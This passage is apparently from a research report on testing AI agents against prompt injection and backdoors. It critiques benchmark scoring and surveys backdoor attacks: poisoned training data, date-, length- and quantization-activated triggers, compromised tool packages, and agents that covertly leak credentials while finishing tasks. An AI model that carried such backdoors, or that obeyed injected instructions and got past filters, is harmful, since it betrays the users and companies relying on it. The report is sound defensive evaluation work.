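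Bhagwatkar and colleagues restored the missing data and loosened some checks on the user's task. GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%, while the attack success rate hardly changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%. In the repaired version of the bill task, the agent sent the attacker's transfer and also paid the bill, so a user who looked only at the bill would have noticed nothing wrong.

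The repairs also changed the comparison between defences. On the original benchmark, adding the output filter raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 68%. After the tasks and checks were fixed, the filter made almost no difference, with utility at 72.6% when it was used and 72.2% when it was not.

The complaint about strict checks is more debatable. In one task, the user wants the agent to send a colleague, Alice, a summary of an article. AgentDojo requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one new message. The attacker's goal is to send Alice a link, so an agent that sends both messages fails the user's task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider this a scoring error. But AgentDojo's utility under attack is designed to exclude runs with side effects, such as an extra message with the attacker's link.

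Both definitions are reasonable. The stricter one measures how often the user gets a correct result and nothing else. The looser one is more useful for backdoors, because a tester needs to know how often the agent finishes the user's task while also performing the target action, and the strict definition doesn't distinguish those runs from ordinary failures.

Loosening a check can make it too lenient. In the run that Bhagwatkar and colleagues print to illustrate the problem, the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user. They report that the repaired scorer counts the task as complete. Either the printed run leaves out a message or the new check is too lenient. It would be sensible to test any scorer on a few runs with known outcomes, including one where the agent does only what the attacker wants.

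### InjecAgent measures attacks without utility

InjecAgent reports how often attacks succeed but not how often the agent completes the user's task, so a defence that stops the agent working can score as well as a good one. For example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a small classifier that looks for prompt injections in tool outputs. On InjecAgent's stronger attacks, it reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate from 3.8% to zero. On AgentDojo, the same classifier reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 83% to 41%. The team also added data-stealing attacks to τ-Bench. The classifier stopped all of them, but it reduced task completion when there was no attack from 52% to 7%.

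InjecAgent's attacks are also old. The benchmark has a basic set and an "enhanced" set that emphatically tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. In the audit, the basic attacks succeeded on GPT-4o 8.3% of the time and the enhanced ones only 3.8%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned to ignore such blatant wording. However, on Llama 3.3 70B the enhanced attacks succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the basic ones. A low attack success rate on InjecAgent may therefore only mean that a developer trained the model on similar wording.

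Some cases are also ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to read the latest email about a project, and the supposed attack is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. Without more context, even a person might not recognise this as an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame such cases for the few attacks their filter missed.

They advise against using scores from InjecAgent or ASB to evaluate AI security in future. They recommend a repaired version of AgentDojo, which they credit with an "instrumental role" in starting research on indirect prompt injection. This seems fair, since AgentDojo's main faults were in particular tasks and checks. Others could correct these because Debenedetti and colleagues had published the code and made it easy to extend.

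### Why a simple filter almost solved the benchmarks

The output filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested is a second language model placed between the tools and the agent. It receives the user's request and the tool's output, removes any instruction unrelated to the request, and passes on the rest. It needs no training, and the team used the same prompt for every benchmark.

| Benchmark, with GPT-4o | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
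|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| τ-Bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| ASB, original version | 67.5% | 16.3% |

In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, but this is not true of ASB. They explain that some of ASB's attack tools do harmless things, so the filter has no basis for removing the text that mentions them. The results on the other three benchmarks are still striking for such a simple method.

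These results could mean that the filter is a strong defence. In its favour, it worked with several backbone models, and it still stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks when the team used other models to run the filter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the filter's model is unlikely to have memorised the benchmarks, because they date the release of all three prompt-injection benchmarks to after GPT-4o's training cutoff.

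The other explanation is that the attacks were easy to recognise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues favour this explanation and criticise the benchmarks for it. AgentDojo's standard attacks use the same tags and similar wording each time, so a filter can remove them by detecting the format, without having to determine whether an instruction is legitimate. When the team wrote attacks to get past the filter, the success rate in AgentDojo's Slack environment rose from zero to 30%. In another test, they hid a standard attack in an unusual character encoding. The filter identified the encoding as suspicious but decoded the message and passed the readable instruction to the agent.

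These results support the second explanation, at least partly. The filter did make attacks harder, since a rival defence let through 76% of the stronger attacks, but it got its perfect score in a test where the attacker did not try to evade it. When a simple defence reduces attack success to zero, the benchmark cannot show whether a better defence exists.

With the filter on and no attack, GPT-4o's success on AgentDojo tasks also fell from 83% to 74%, or to 68% according to the paper's more detailed results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed more often with the filter, and attributed seven failures to mistakes by the agent and two to the filter removing something the agent needed. They also report that the filter produced no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with those two cases unless their count left them out.

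A perfect score on these tests is almost irrelevant to backdoors. The filter targets instructions, and a backdoor's trigger may contain none. If the trigger is a supplier's name, the filter should leave it in the invoice, because the agent needs it to make the payment. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the tools are secure apart from the data they return. These assumptions exclude triggers in the request and malicious tool code.

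### Tasks that are too predictable

A benchmark with better attacks and correct scoring can still favour defences that would be unusable in practice. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes three criticisms of the existing tasks.

Their main complaint is that an agent can plan most of AgentDojo's tasks completely before it starts. For example, paying a particular bill takes one call to read the file and another to send the money. They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it discovers. A defence can therefore do well by fixing the plan at the start and blocking everything else.

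The benchmarks also contain few legitimate instructions from third parties. On a real shopping site, the checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, and an agent has to follow it to finish the purchase. If the only instructions in a test environment come from attackers, a defence can ignore all of them without losing any utility. This weakens the claim that the output filter had no false positives on AgentDojo, since that benchmark contains few helpful instructions that the filter could mistake for attacks.

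Finally, Li and colleagues consider the tasks too simple. They compared the average task in each benchmark with their own replacement, AgentDyn.

| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ASB | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and everyday life. Each requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction along the way. Combining these tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security cases. AgentDyn also restricts where attackers can put their text. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, which an outsider could not normally edit. In AgentDyn, the attacker has to buy an advertising banner on the page.

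Li and colleagues tested ten defences, and most either let many attacks through or made the agent nearly useless. These are some of the results:

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o alone | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool outputs that a classifier finds suspicious | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
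| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks any departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Uses a different model, trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite figures for AgentDojo in which it stopped every attack and completed 54% of ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn it also stopped every attack, but only because the agent completed no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues had anticipated this weakness in 2024, warning that their own Tool Filter would fail when an agent could not know in advance which tools it would need. They also noted that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools required for the user's task were enough to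 carry out the attack.

However, AgentDyn does not show how these defences would perform in a typical company. Li and colleagues made every task depend on replanning and a helpful instruction, which is the worst case for a defence like CaMeL. If half of a company's tasks resembled AgentDojo's and half AgentDyn's, CaMeL might complete about 27% of them. Few companies would accept that rate, but it is well above CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn. The right mix depends on the agent's job, and paying routine invoices is probably closer to AgentDojo's tasks than to AgentDyn's.

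Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped at unexpected steps, such as requesting a one-time passcode. The instruction let them measure utility, but it removed a safeguard that a company might keep for payments. They acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, and they focused on slightly older ones because developers have probably trained newer models on common attack texts. They did not test Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter, so it is unclear whether the filter can distinguish a helpful login prompt from an attack.

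A low attack success rate on AgentDyn can be misleading, because the agent may not be capable enough to carry out the attack. With no defence, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded only 12% of the time, but the model completed 10% of its ordinary tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) credits the term for this, "security by incompetence", to WASP, a benchmark for web agents.

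AgentDyn contains no backdoors, but its criticisms also apply to backdoor tests. A backdoor's trigger can be an event during a task, such as the server error in Microsoft's demonstration of Lazarus. An agent that takes three or four predictable steps in one application encounters few such events. Longer tasks with logins, passcodes and changes of plan give a tester more places to put a trigger, and make a hidden trigger more likely to appear by chance.

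### Attacks that never reach the agent

The most basic fault in a security test is failing to deliver the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* examined a benchmark in which 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent because the scenarios and the harness didn't match. The harness ran these cases on harmless default content and still counted them as attacks. An agent that would have obeyed all 39 missing texts could therefore have appeared to resist 91% of the attacks.

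The benchmark also miscounted false rejections, which are legitimate requests that a defence blocks. The scorer treated a model's inability to produce a tool call as a blocked call, so even an agent with no defence had a high rate of false rejections. The benchmark saved only overall percentages, with no record of each run's tool calls, inputs or outputs, so nobody could have found the missing attacks by reading the results. A backdoor test could easily lose its attacks in the same way. If the harness shortens or rewrites the text that contains the trigger, the backdoor will not activate, and the tester may conclude that a defence has removed it.

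A full record also shows why an attack failed. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) criticises the attack success rate for combining failures at different layers. The paper separates cases where the model refuses, the model passes on part of the malicious content, another part of the agent intercepts the action, or the attack gets through. For backdoors, a refusal and an interception mean very different things. If a payment limit stops a backdoored invoice agent from sending money to the attacker, the company loses nothing that time, but the backdoor still works and may succeed with a smaller amount.

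*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of the five benchmarks it examined relied mainly on yes-or-no checks of the environment's state or the agent's tool calls. It recommends analysing the whole trajectory instead. If a backdoor is meant to make an agent send money, a state check is still the best evidence that the money moved, but the trajectory can show that the agent tried to send it and failed.

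### What happens after the task ends

Most of these tests also end too soon to reveal delayed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that AgentDojo does not cover a user who gives the agent several tasks without resetting its context. Their example is an injection that tells the agent to wait for a later task that provides the right tools. AgentDojo would record this attack as failed, because nothing harmful happens before the first task ends. InjecAgent stops even earlier, after the agent responds to a single tool output.

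Researchers have built tests for delayed attacks, but mostly as separate benchmarks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) groups AgentDojo, ASB, InjecAgent and AgentDyn as benchmarks that evaluate completed runs, and puts tests of poisoned memory, malicious tool descriptions and attacks spread over several web pages in another group. Separate benchmarks make it hard to compare the risks for one agent, because each may use different tasks, tools and definitions of success. ASB is the main exception, since it tests prompt injection, memory poisoning and a backdoor in the same framework. However, it uses fixed tool replies and scores by tool name, which limits what that comparison can establish.

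## Deciding which attackers and triggers to cover

No benchmark covers every attack, so a tester has to choose which ones to include. The first step in building or judging a benchmark is to write down what the attacker controls, what triggers the backdoor and what the backdoor makes the agent do. A result applies only to attacks that fit this description.

The attacker's access limits the choice of trigger. In the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, the attacker only plants documents on the web and knows nothing about the finished agent's harness or chat format. In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker trains and publishes a checkpoint, and can run popular harnesses beforehand to study them. Neither attacker can choose the model's users or the tasks they give it. So either the trigger has to occur naturally in the victim's work, or the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it.

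Hu and colleagues tested both an ordinary trigger and a rare one. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own staff would supply in their normal work. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to plant, for example on a web page. With 32 attempts per prompt, the ordinary trigger had a 92.7% success rate on the largest model, while the rare one reached only 10.5%. The test prompts used paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned to recognise a kind of path and not just a list of strings. A tester who planted only the rare string would have badly underestimated the risk from poisoned pretraining data.

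### Triggers in requests and observations

In their 2024 paper on agent backdoors, Yang and colleagues set out a framework that later work still uses. They describe an agent that repeatedly thinks, acts and observes the result. At step $i$, the model produces a thought and an action, written together as $ta_i$:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_{<i}$ are the earlier thoughts and actions, $o_{<i}$ are the earlier observations (the tool outputs), and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. An attacker who can influence $\theta$ can train the model to respond to a trigger in the request or in an observation, and can change what the model does at any step, from the first thought to the final answer, $ta_N$.

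Yang and colleagues tested both trigger locations on an agent for WebShop, a simulated online shop. In their Query-Attack, a request for sneakers makes the agent search only among Adidas products. In their Observation-Attack, the agent searches the whole shop but buys Adidas sneakers if they appear in the results, even when another pair would suit the user better. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on data that included about 350 clean shopping examples and up to 50 poisoned ones.

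| Poisoned examples | Attack success, trigger in request | Attack success, trigger in observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The model learned the trigger in the request more easily. In the first row, a clean agent behaves as the attacker wants 9% of the time by chance, so someone who saw only the 17% success rate with five poisoned examples might attribute all of it to the backdoor.

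For the second attack, Yang and colleagues kept only test requests for which a normal search returned Adidas products. Without this filter, they would have counted a run as a failed attack even when the trigger never appeared. A tester who puts a trigger in a tool's output also has to check that the trigger appears, because the agent may never call that tool.

A trigger in the request does not have to take effect immediately. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to delete one file. The agent opens the directory and lists its contents normally, then deletes everything in it. A test that ends after the first few steps would miss the deletion.

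The task completion rate can also hide the attack, even when the trigger is present. With 50 poisoned examples and the trigger in the request, the agent completed 94% of sneaker purchases, compared with 86% for the clean agent. But its average reward, which measures how well the purchase matched the request, fell from 65 to 48.

### Backdoors that leave the answer correct

Some attacks change only the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues call this a Thought-Attack, although the harm usually comes from an action. Their example is an agent that always uses one particular translation tool. An attacker who runs that tool can return an accurate translation and keep a copy of the document.

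This agent will pass a test that compares its translation with a correct one. The attacker has changed $ta_1$ through $ta_{N-1}$ but not the distribution of $ta_N$, so the clean and backdoored agents get the same score no matter how many of these tests the tester runs. To find the backdoor, the tester has to check which tools the agent called.

Yang and colleagues did this with 80 translation examples in the training data and three translation tools. They varied the share of examples that used the target tool. The backdoored agents became more likely to call it, and completed about as many tasks as the clean agent. They also measured how often an agent used only the target tool and how often it called that tool at least once. The second measure is the right one for eavesdropping, because a single call can leak the document.

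This experiment is weaker evidence of a backdoor than the shopping ones. A model trained on examples that use one of three equivalent tools will naturally come to prefer that tool, and the preference does no harm if the tool is not malicious. The tester therefore has to decide before the test which calls are unauthorised.

*Kerkoporta* describes a clearer case, in which a coding agent reads a tool result containing the trigger, makes a harmful call alongside its legitimate one, and then finishes the user's job. In the paper's example, the final reply mentions only the job. None of Yang and colleagues' three named attacks combines a trigger in an observation with a correct final answer. It is simpler for a tester to record separately where the trigger appears and how the attack affects the answer.

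*Kerkoporta* also includes a target action that wipes the agent's workspace. Any test of task completion would detect this, because the agent can't finish its task once the files are deleted. A benchmark that tested only destructive actions would therefore make backdoors look easier to detect than they are.

### Who supplies the trigger

*BadAgent* (2024) classifies triggers by how the attacker delivers them. The attacker inserts active triggers into the model's input and leaves passive triggers in the environment, such as on a web page, for the agent to find.

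The experiments tested three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on operating-system commands, web navigation and online shopping. According to Matsuoka, active triggers made agents download malicious software, while passive ones made them click a harmful page element or buy a product the attacker had chosen. Attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time in every reported configuration. Matsuoka also cautions that these results don't show that tiny amounts of poison are enough. The attacker needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half of the fine-tuning data for the task.

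Active triggers and Query-Attacks both involve a trigger in the request, but different people may type it. The attacker types it in *BadAgent*, while an ordinary customer who wants sneakers types it in Yang and colleagues' shopping example. A company whose agent accepts requests only from employees can treat the first case as unlikely, but its employees could still set off the second kind of trigger by accident. The description of an attack should therefore include who supplies the trigger.

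### Dates and lengths as triggers

Attackers can use triggers other than words. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) groups earlier work into explicit planted triggers, harmless-looking meanings, combinations of triggers, conditions that build up over time, and manipulation of the model's reasoning. The last describes a backdoor's effect more than its trigger, but testers can use the other four as a checklist.

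A date is one of the simplest trigger conditions. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises an attack called SilentCall, in which an agent behaves correctly until the system clock reaches a chosen year. After that, it makes an extra tool call alongside its legitimate ones to send out credentials, and does not mention this in its reply. The attack worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Moving the clock forward tests for this only if the harness passes the new date to the model.

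*MetaBackdoor* (2026) explains how the length of an input can serve as a trigger. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, needs information about the position of each token (a word or part of a word) to tell one word order from another. A model can therefore learn to behave differently once the input passes a certain length, whatever its content. In the paper's basic attack, the model misclassifies inputs that meet the length condition.

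A backdoor that triggers when the context passes a certain length can activate in a long conversation without any action by the attacker. Agents are especially exposed because the harness adds each plan and tool output to the context, so a long job may cross the threshold even if the user's request was short. The trigger contains no suspicious text for a filter to remove. However, some harnesses condense long sessions into summaries, which might keep the context below the threshold.

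Most agent benchmarks would miss this trigger because their tasks are too short. A tester can run the same task at several lengths by adding harmless material, such as old build logs. Models often become less accurate with long inputs, so if an agent makes more mistakes of every kind, the length is probably the cause. An agent that starts repeatedly making the same unauthorised call deserves investigation.

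### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands on a developer's machine. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run code remotely. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tested this threat on two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

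For each model, *Kerkoporta* planted backdoors with three target actions, including the workspace wipe. It first tested the backdoors on tasks similar to the training data, then on five open-source projects that the models had not seen in training.

| Poisoned trajectories per 100 clean ones | Attack success on familiar tasks | Attack success on new projects |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
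| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

A tester who planted the weaker version and tested it only on familiar tasks would greatly overestimate how well it works on unfamiliar ones. These large amounts of poison also suit an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint and controls all of its training data, but not one who slips a few examples into someone else's dataset.

The harness made a large difference too. The team had written the poisoned trajectories for Claude Code. With the same checkpoints and no further training, the attack still worked in two other harnesses, but less often:

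| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91% | 77% | 63% |

The drop in Codex probably occurs because Codex expects shell commands in a different form. An attacker can also deliberately restrict a backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, the backdoor needed both the trigger and a particular tool in the harness's tool list. With both present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. When the team removed the tool or switched to Pi, success fell to zero. A company that tests a checkpoint in a simple research harness and then deploys it in a different one could therefore miss the backdoor even if it guesses the trigger.

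*Kerkoporta* also provides evidence on whether backdoors survive reinforcement learning, as Boisvert and colleagues had expected they would. Attack success barely changed after 12 to 22 training steps on ordinary coding tasks, ending at 96% on the smaller model and 84% on the larger. Because this training was short and run by the attacker, the result does not establish whether backdoors would survive a developer's longer training.

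That training was meant to restore the coding ability the models lost when the team planted the backdoor, and the paper's claim that it recovered "most or all" of the loss is overstated. The smaller model ended above its original score on one benchmark and slightly below it on the other. The larger model's overall scores hardly improved and stayed well below the original. They came close to or passed the original only when the team excluded runs that timed out, which a user would count as failures.

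### When the deployed weights differ from the tested ones

Many people who run open models on their own hardware first quantize them to save memory. Quantization lowers the precision of the weights by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. If those values were 0.1 apart, for example, 0.18 and 0.22 would both become 0.2.

This rounding lets an attacker hide a backdoor from anyone who tests the original file. The attacker first makes a malicious model with weights $\theta_h$, and then looks for different full-precision weights $\theta_*$ that behave well but round to the same values:

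$$Q(\theta_*) = Q(\theta_h)$$

Here $Q$ is the quantization step. The victim downloads $\theta_*$, tests it, finds nothing wrong, and then turns it into the malicious model by quantizing it, which is a routine procedure.

Earlier researchers had shown that a backdoor in a model that writes text can stay inactive until the model is quantized. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) extended this to agents that call tools. Liu and Yan tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three target actions: calling an unneeded diagnostic tool, inserting a marker into a tool's input, and recommending a particular travel company. At full precision, none of the models performed the target action on any triggered test input. After quantization, attack success ranged from 76% to 100% and was above 90% in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and action.

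These figures come from whichever of three quantized formats worked best for the attacker in each case, so the average user would face a somewhat lower risk. But the best format varied, and a tester could not have predicted which one to check. Liu and Yan also served one file at full precision, where it behaved normally, and at 4-bit precision, where it performed the target action on every attempt.

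The trigger could also arrive in a tool's output. In 30 trials with a quantized model, it set off the attack every time. The attack never occurred in another 30 trials with the same output but no trigger, and it never occurred when the model ran at full precision.

Liu and Yan recommend testing a checkpoint at full precision and in every quantized format, then investigating any difference. This is good advice, but comparing them only on ordinary tasks is not enough. Without the trigger, the quantized models never called the attacker's diagnostic tool, so on that measure both versions would have looked clean. Even when testing the deployed format, the tester still needs the right trigger to find the attack, as with an ordinary backdoor.

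The attack does not work with every rounding method. In a small experiment, it succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ, which rounds each weight independently, but never with GPTQ, which adjusts the rounding of each weight to compensate for errors in others. GPTQ is not a defence, however, because the undisguised malicious model still worked after GPTQ, and an attacker who did not expect a full-precision test could publish that model instead. Liu and Yan did not test the formats used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally.

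### Tools that change after a test

A tool can be harmless when the company tests it and become malicious later. The package postmark-mcp had fifteen clean versions before the sixteenth began copying every outgoing email to its developer. A careful review of the fifteenth would have found nothing wrong, and people who updated automatically would then have installed the sixteenth without any review.

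Avoiding unknown developers is not enough to prevent this. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports a similar case in an official package with more than 190,000 monthly downloads. Version 1.26.0 was clean. On 17 November 2026, an attacker with access to the publishing system released 1.26.1, which stole passwords and access tokens. After the package index quarantined it, the attacker released 1.26.2, which hid the malicious code better. The framework worked normally in both malicious versions.

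Neither package had a trigger, but an attacker could deliver a backdoor by the same route. The usual test of an agent would not find it. The code in Microsoft's package could run whenever Python started, even if no agent used the framework, so a trajectory would not show it. To catch such code, a tester has to compare the new version of the package with the old one and record outgoing network connections during the test.

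The tester should also install the new version on an isolated machine with no real credentials. As Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security, "By the time anyone checks it, the code has already run." Between tests, the company can keep each package at a set version until it approves an update. This does not help with a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the operator can change the tool without the company installing anything.

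Checkpoints should be treated the same way. Help Net Security's article on Lazarus reports that Microsoft's security team recommends comparing each checkpoint with its claimed base model before deployment and after every update.

### A coverage table for a coding agent

Suppose a software company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on both its own and public trajectories, and quantizes it to 4 bits. The model runs in a harness that keeps notes about each project between sessions. The company writes its own tool descriptions but installs the tools' code from a public package index. It tests the agent in the same harness that its developers use.

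The table below lists what this company has tested. "Tested" means that the tester planted a known backdoor in a copy of the agent, then ran that copy on tasks with and without the trigger.

| Attacker's access | Words in the request | Content of a tool's output | Date | Length of the context | Precision of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | **Tested:** poisoned examples added before fine-tuning | **Tested:** trigger in a project file | **Untested:** no poisoned examples with dates | **Untested:** training examples too short | **Inapplicable:** attacker must control the weights |
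| Weights | **Tested:** backdoor planted before the company's fine-tuning | **Tested:** trigger in a failed build's log | **Tested:** clock moved past the chosen date | **Untested:** test jobs too short | **Tested:** full-precision and 4-bit versions compared |
| Memory | **Tested:** false note saved, then retrieved in a later session | **Untested:** no note refers to a tool's output | **Untested:** no note refers to a date | **Untested:** no note refers to long jobs | **Inapplicable:** quantization does not change notes |
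| Tools | **Tested:** altered tool reacts to a word copied from the request | **Untested:** no altered tool reacts to another tool's output | **Tested:** clock moved and network traffic recorded | **Inapplicable:** the code receives its own inputs, not the context | **Inapplicable:** the code does not use the model's weights |

The rows need separate tests because a backdoor's location affects how well it works. When Feng and colleagues attacked agents built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory. A good result against attacks on tools would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk from attacks on memory.

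The company has tested nine of the 20 cells, but it hasn't necessarily covered 45% of the risk, because each tested cell covers only one or two examples from a huge range of possible triggers, and some untested cells may matter more than others. The company should probably start with context length, since it has tested nothing in that column, coding jobs often run long, and the tester can add length without inventing a new attack. The untested date trigger in the training data seems less urgent because the company has already tested a date trigger in the weights, and the final agent would behave similarly.

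The table also leaves out the target action, so the tester should record it for each tested cell. If every planted backdoor deletes files, the company learns little about one that leaks source code while still completing the user's task. A sensible minimum is to test one action that spoils the user's result and one that leaves it intact.

The inapplicable cells depend on facts about the agent that may change. If the company starts loading tool descriptions from outside servers, an attacker could use a description to instruct the model to misuse a tool during long jobs, and the cell for tools and context length would change from inapplicable to untested. Tested cells also become untested when the company changes the harness, the quantization format or the version of a tool.

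## What to measure and how to score it

After choosing which attackers and triggers to cover, a tester has to decide what to measure in each run. BackdoorAgent, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, is a good starting point because it tests attacks on planning, memory and tools in the same agents and scores them all the same way. Its results support an important warning about task scores, but the figures in its abstract are mislabeled, and its three scores leave out much of what a tester needs to know about a backdoor.

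### Seven attacks and three scores

BackdoorAgent recreates seven attacks from earlier papers. BadChain and BadAgent target the agent's planning. PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison target its memory or document store. AdvAgent and DemonAgent target its tools and environment. For each attack, Feng and colleagues altered only one component. They tested agents built for four kinds of work.

| Application | What the agent does | What the attacker wants | How the scorer checks the task |
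|---|---|---|---|
| Agent QA | Answers questions from retrieved documents | A fluent but incorrect answer | Exact match with the right answer |
| Agent Code | Writes programs and runs them | A destructive operation, such as deleting a database | Unit tests |
| Agent Web | Uses websites, including their images | The wrong purchase | Task completion |
| Agent Drive | Makes a series of driving decisions | Unsafe control, such as a sudden stop | Safety constraints |

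The three figures reported for each agent are clean accuracy (also called benign utility), attack success rate, and accuracy under attack (also called utility under attack). The last two come from the same triggered runs.

### High attack success with little loss of accuracy

Attacks often succeed without much effect on accuracy. When Feng and colleagues used AgentPoison on a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, the attack succeeded in 88.34% of triggered runs, while accuracy fell from 78.45% without the attack to 75.89% with it. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would probably attribute such a small drop to chance.

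The results vary a lot, as these examples show.

| Application and model | Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-72B | AgentPoison | 88.34% | 78.45% | 75.89% |
| Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentPoison | 86.52% | 75.80% | 85.40% |
| Code, Gemini 3 Flash | TrojanRAG | 91.43% | 56.54% | 31.90% |
| QA, GPT-5 mini | PoisonedRAG | 93.48% | 77.64% | 57.38% |

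Accuracy under attack was nearly ten points higher on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it fell by 20 points or more on the Gemini and GPT models, a drop that a developer might well notice. So some backdoors lower the task score, but a stable score is no evidence that an agent is free of them.

The two rates for triggered runs also don't reveal how often the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. They only set limits. If $a$ is the attack success rate, $u$ is accuracy under attack and $c$ is the share of runs in which both happened, then

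$$\max(0,\ a+u-1)\ \le\ c\ \le\ \min(a,\ u)$$

For the Qwen coding agent, $c$ must be between 64% and 76%. The attack therefore succeeded without spoiling the task in most triggered runs.

The same calculation gives a strange result for Agent QA. With Gemini 3 Flash under PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded in 81.61% of runs and the agent answered correctly in 87.10%, so both must have happened in at least 68% of runs. But the attacker's goal in Agent QA is an incorrect answer, and an incorrect answer cannot exactly match the right one. The scorer may have counted something else as a successful attack, such as an intermediate step that used the poisoned document, or the two rates may come from different runs. Either way, the Agent QA results are weaker evidence of hidden attacks than the Agent Code results, because an agent can delete a database and still write a program that passes its tests.

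Feng and colleagues also misquote one of their own results. They report that accuracy rose under AgentPoison from 71.25% to 73.77% for an Agent QA agent built on Kimi K2. Their detailed results list 56.39% for that attack, a fall of about 15 points. The 73.77% figure is for AdvAgent, in the next column. The error remains in the July 2026 version in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The general finding doesn't depend on this example, since accuracy did rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

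### The "trigger persistence" figures

For agents with a GPT backbone, the paper's abstract reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for attacks on memory and 60.28% for attacks on tools. A later table gives the same numbers as average attack success rates. They measure the share of triggered runs in which the attack worked, not how long anything lasted, so the abstract's label is wrong, and the ACL version repeats the mistake. The figures of 44%, 78% and 60% given earlier in this report as persistence are therefore attack success rates.

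An attack planted in memory has to influence a later plan or tool call before it can succeed, so its success is evidence that the effect spread. But this leaves open whether the effect would outlast the trigger. In BackdoorAgent, each step adds to the context and removes nothing, so the text with the trigger remains in the model's context at every later step.

The averages also cover less than they appear to. By this report's arithmetic, the planning figure is the average for a single attack, BadChain, on two GPT models in three applications. All three averages leave out Agent Web, and adding the one GPT model tested there lowers each of them.

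| Stage | Attacks in the average | Published average | Average with Agent Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 43.58% | 37.4% |
| Memory | PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison | 77.97% | 67.6% |
| Tools | AdvAgent, DemonAgent | 60.28% | 52.2% |

Leaving out Agent Web makes planning attacks on Claude look much less dangerous. Their published average success rate is 10.43%, but BadChain succeeded in 97.39% of runs on Agent Web. Including that result would raise the average to about 32%.

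An average success rate over different attacks can also be far from each attack's own rate. On the GPT models, AdvAgent succeeded in about 88% of runs and DemonAgent in about 33%, which average to about 60%.

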